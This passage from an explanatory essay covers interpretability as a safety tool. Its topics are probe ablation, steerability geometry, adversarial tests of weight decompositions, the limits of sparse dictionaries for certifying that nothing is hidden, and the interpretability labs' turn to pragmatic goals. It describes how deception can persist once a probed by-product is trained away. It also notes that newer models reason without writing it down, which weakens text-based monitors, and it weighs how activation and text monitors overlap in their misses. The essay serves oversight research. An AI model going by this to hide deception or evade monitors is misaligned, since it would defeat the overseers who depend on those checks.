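Removing a probe's direction w from a model's activations can give misleading results whether or not the model's behavior changes. If behavior stays the same, other layers may have rebuilt the signal, or the model may hold a second copy. If behavior changes, the cause may be damage to other features that overlap with w. Removing a random direction of the same length, and testing unrelated abilities afterwards, would help rule out general damage.

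The geometry of activations can still predict how well steering will work. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) divided the squared distance between two class averages by the total variance within the classes. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering shifted the models' answers. In synthetic vectors, it closely tracked how well the estimated direction matched the true one. Bhattarai and Alhanai caution that the evidence is correlational and doesn't show that models use the measured separation.

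A monitor can catch deception by probing for a reliable by-product of it, even if the model doesn't use the probed direction. But further training could remove the by-product and leave the deception in place, while a signal that the deception depends on is harder to remove without changing the behaviour.

The strongest claim, that an account of a model predicts new behaviour, needs to be tested on cases chosen to make the account fail. Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 components. They trained the split with the aim that removing any combination of the components marked as unimportant for a given input would leave the output unchanged. After 320 steps of searching for the worst combination, they still found removals that changed the output drastically. Random removals would have been a much easier test because they rarely hit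 the worst combination, just as random changes to an activation vector rarely reveal a probe's worst case.

### Can anyone certify that nothing is hidden?

All the claims so far concern features that someone has named or found. To certify a model as safe, researchers would have to show that no dangerous feature exists outside their list. A dictionary's good reconstruction can't show this, because a rare feature may account for very little of the variance. In the earlier Gaussian example, a probe caught nearly every shift of 5 standard deviations along one of 4,096 directions. If that shift marks dangerous inputs, and one input in 1,000 is dangerous, it contributes about 0.0006 percent of the total variance. A dictionary could explain 99.99 percent of the variance and still omit it.

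Dictionaries miss a lot when they can be compared against a full list of known properties. In Karvonen and colleagues' chess networks, linear probes scored 0.98 on a measure of how well they detected properties of the board, while the best SAE entries scored 0.48. Anthropic's researchers judged in 2025 that their circuit-tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

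Several leading researchers have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in 2025 that interpretability would not reliably detect deceptive AI but was still worth having as one layer of defence. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) announced that the team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda's first example was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested, a question that researchers can study without explaining the whole model.

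*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic a year later. The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, and now favours research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

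Lindsey argues for using activation monitors anyway because the alternatives may be getting worse. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning fail when the model doesn't write its reasoning down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads activations doesn't rely on a model's written reasoning.

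The two teams therefore agree more than the labels "sceptic" and "advocate" suggest, and neither offers certification. The geometry supports them, because a finite set of probes and a dictionary with a residual can both miss features that nobody has tested for. How much an imperfect monitor adds is still an open question. Suppose a text monitor misses 10 percent of dangerous cases and an activation monitor misses 20 percent. Together they miss 2 percent if their errors are independent, but still 10 percent if the activation monitor misses every case that the text monitor misses. An operator can measure this overlap on known attacks, but not on the unknown ones that a certificate would have to cover.
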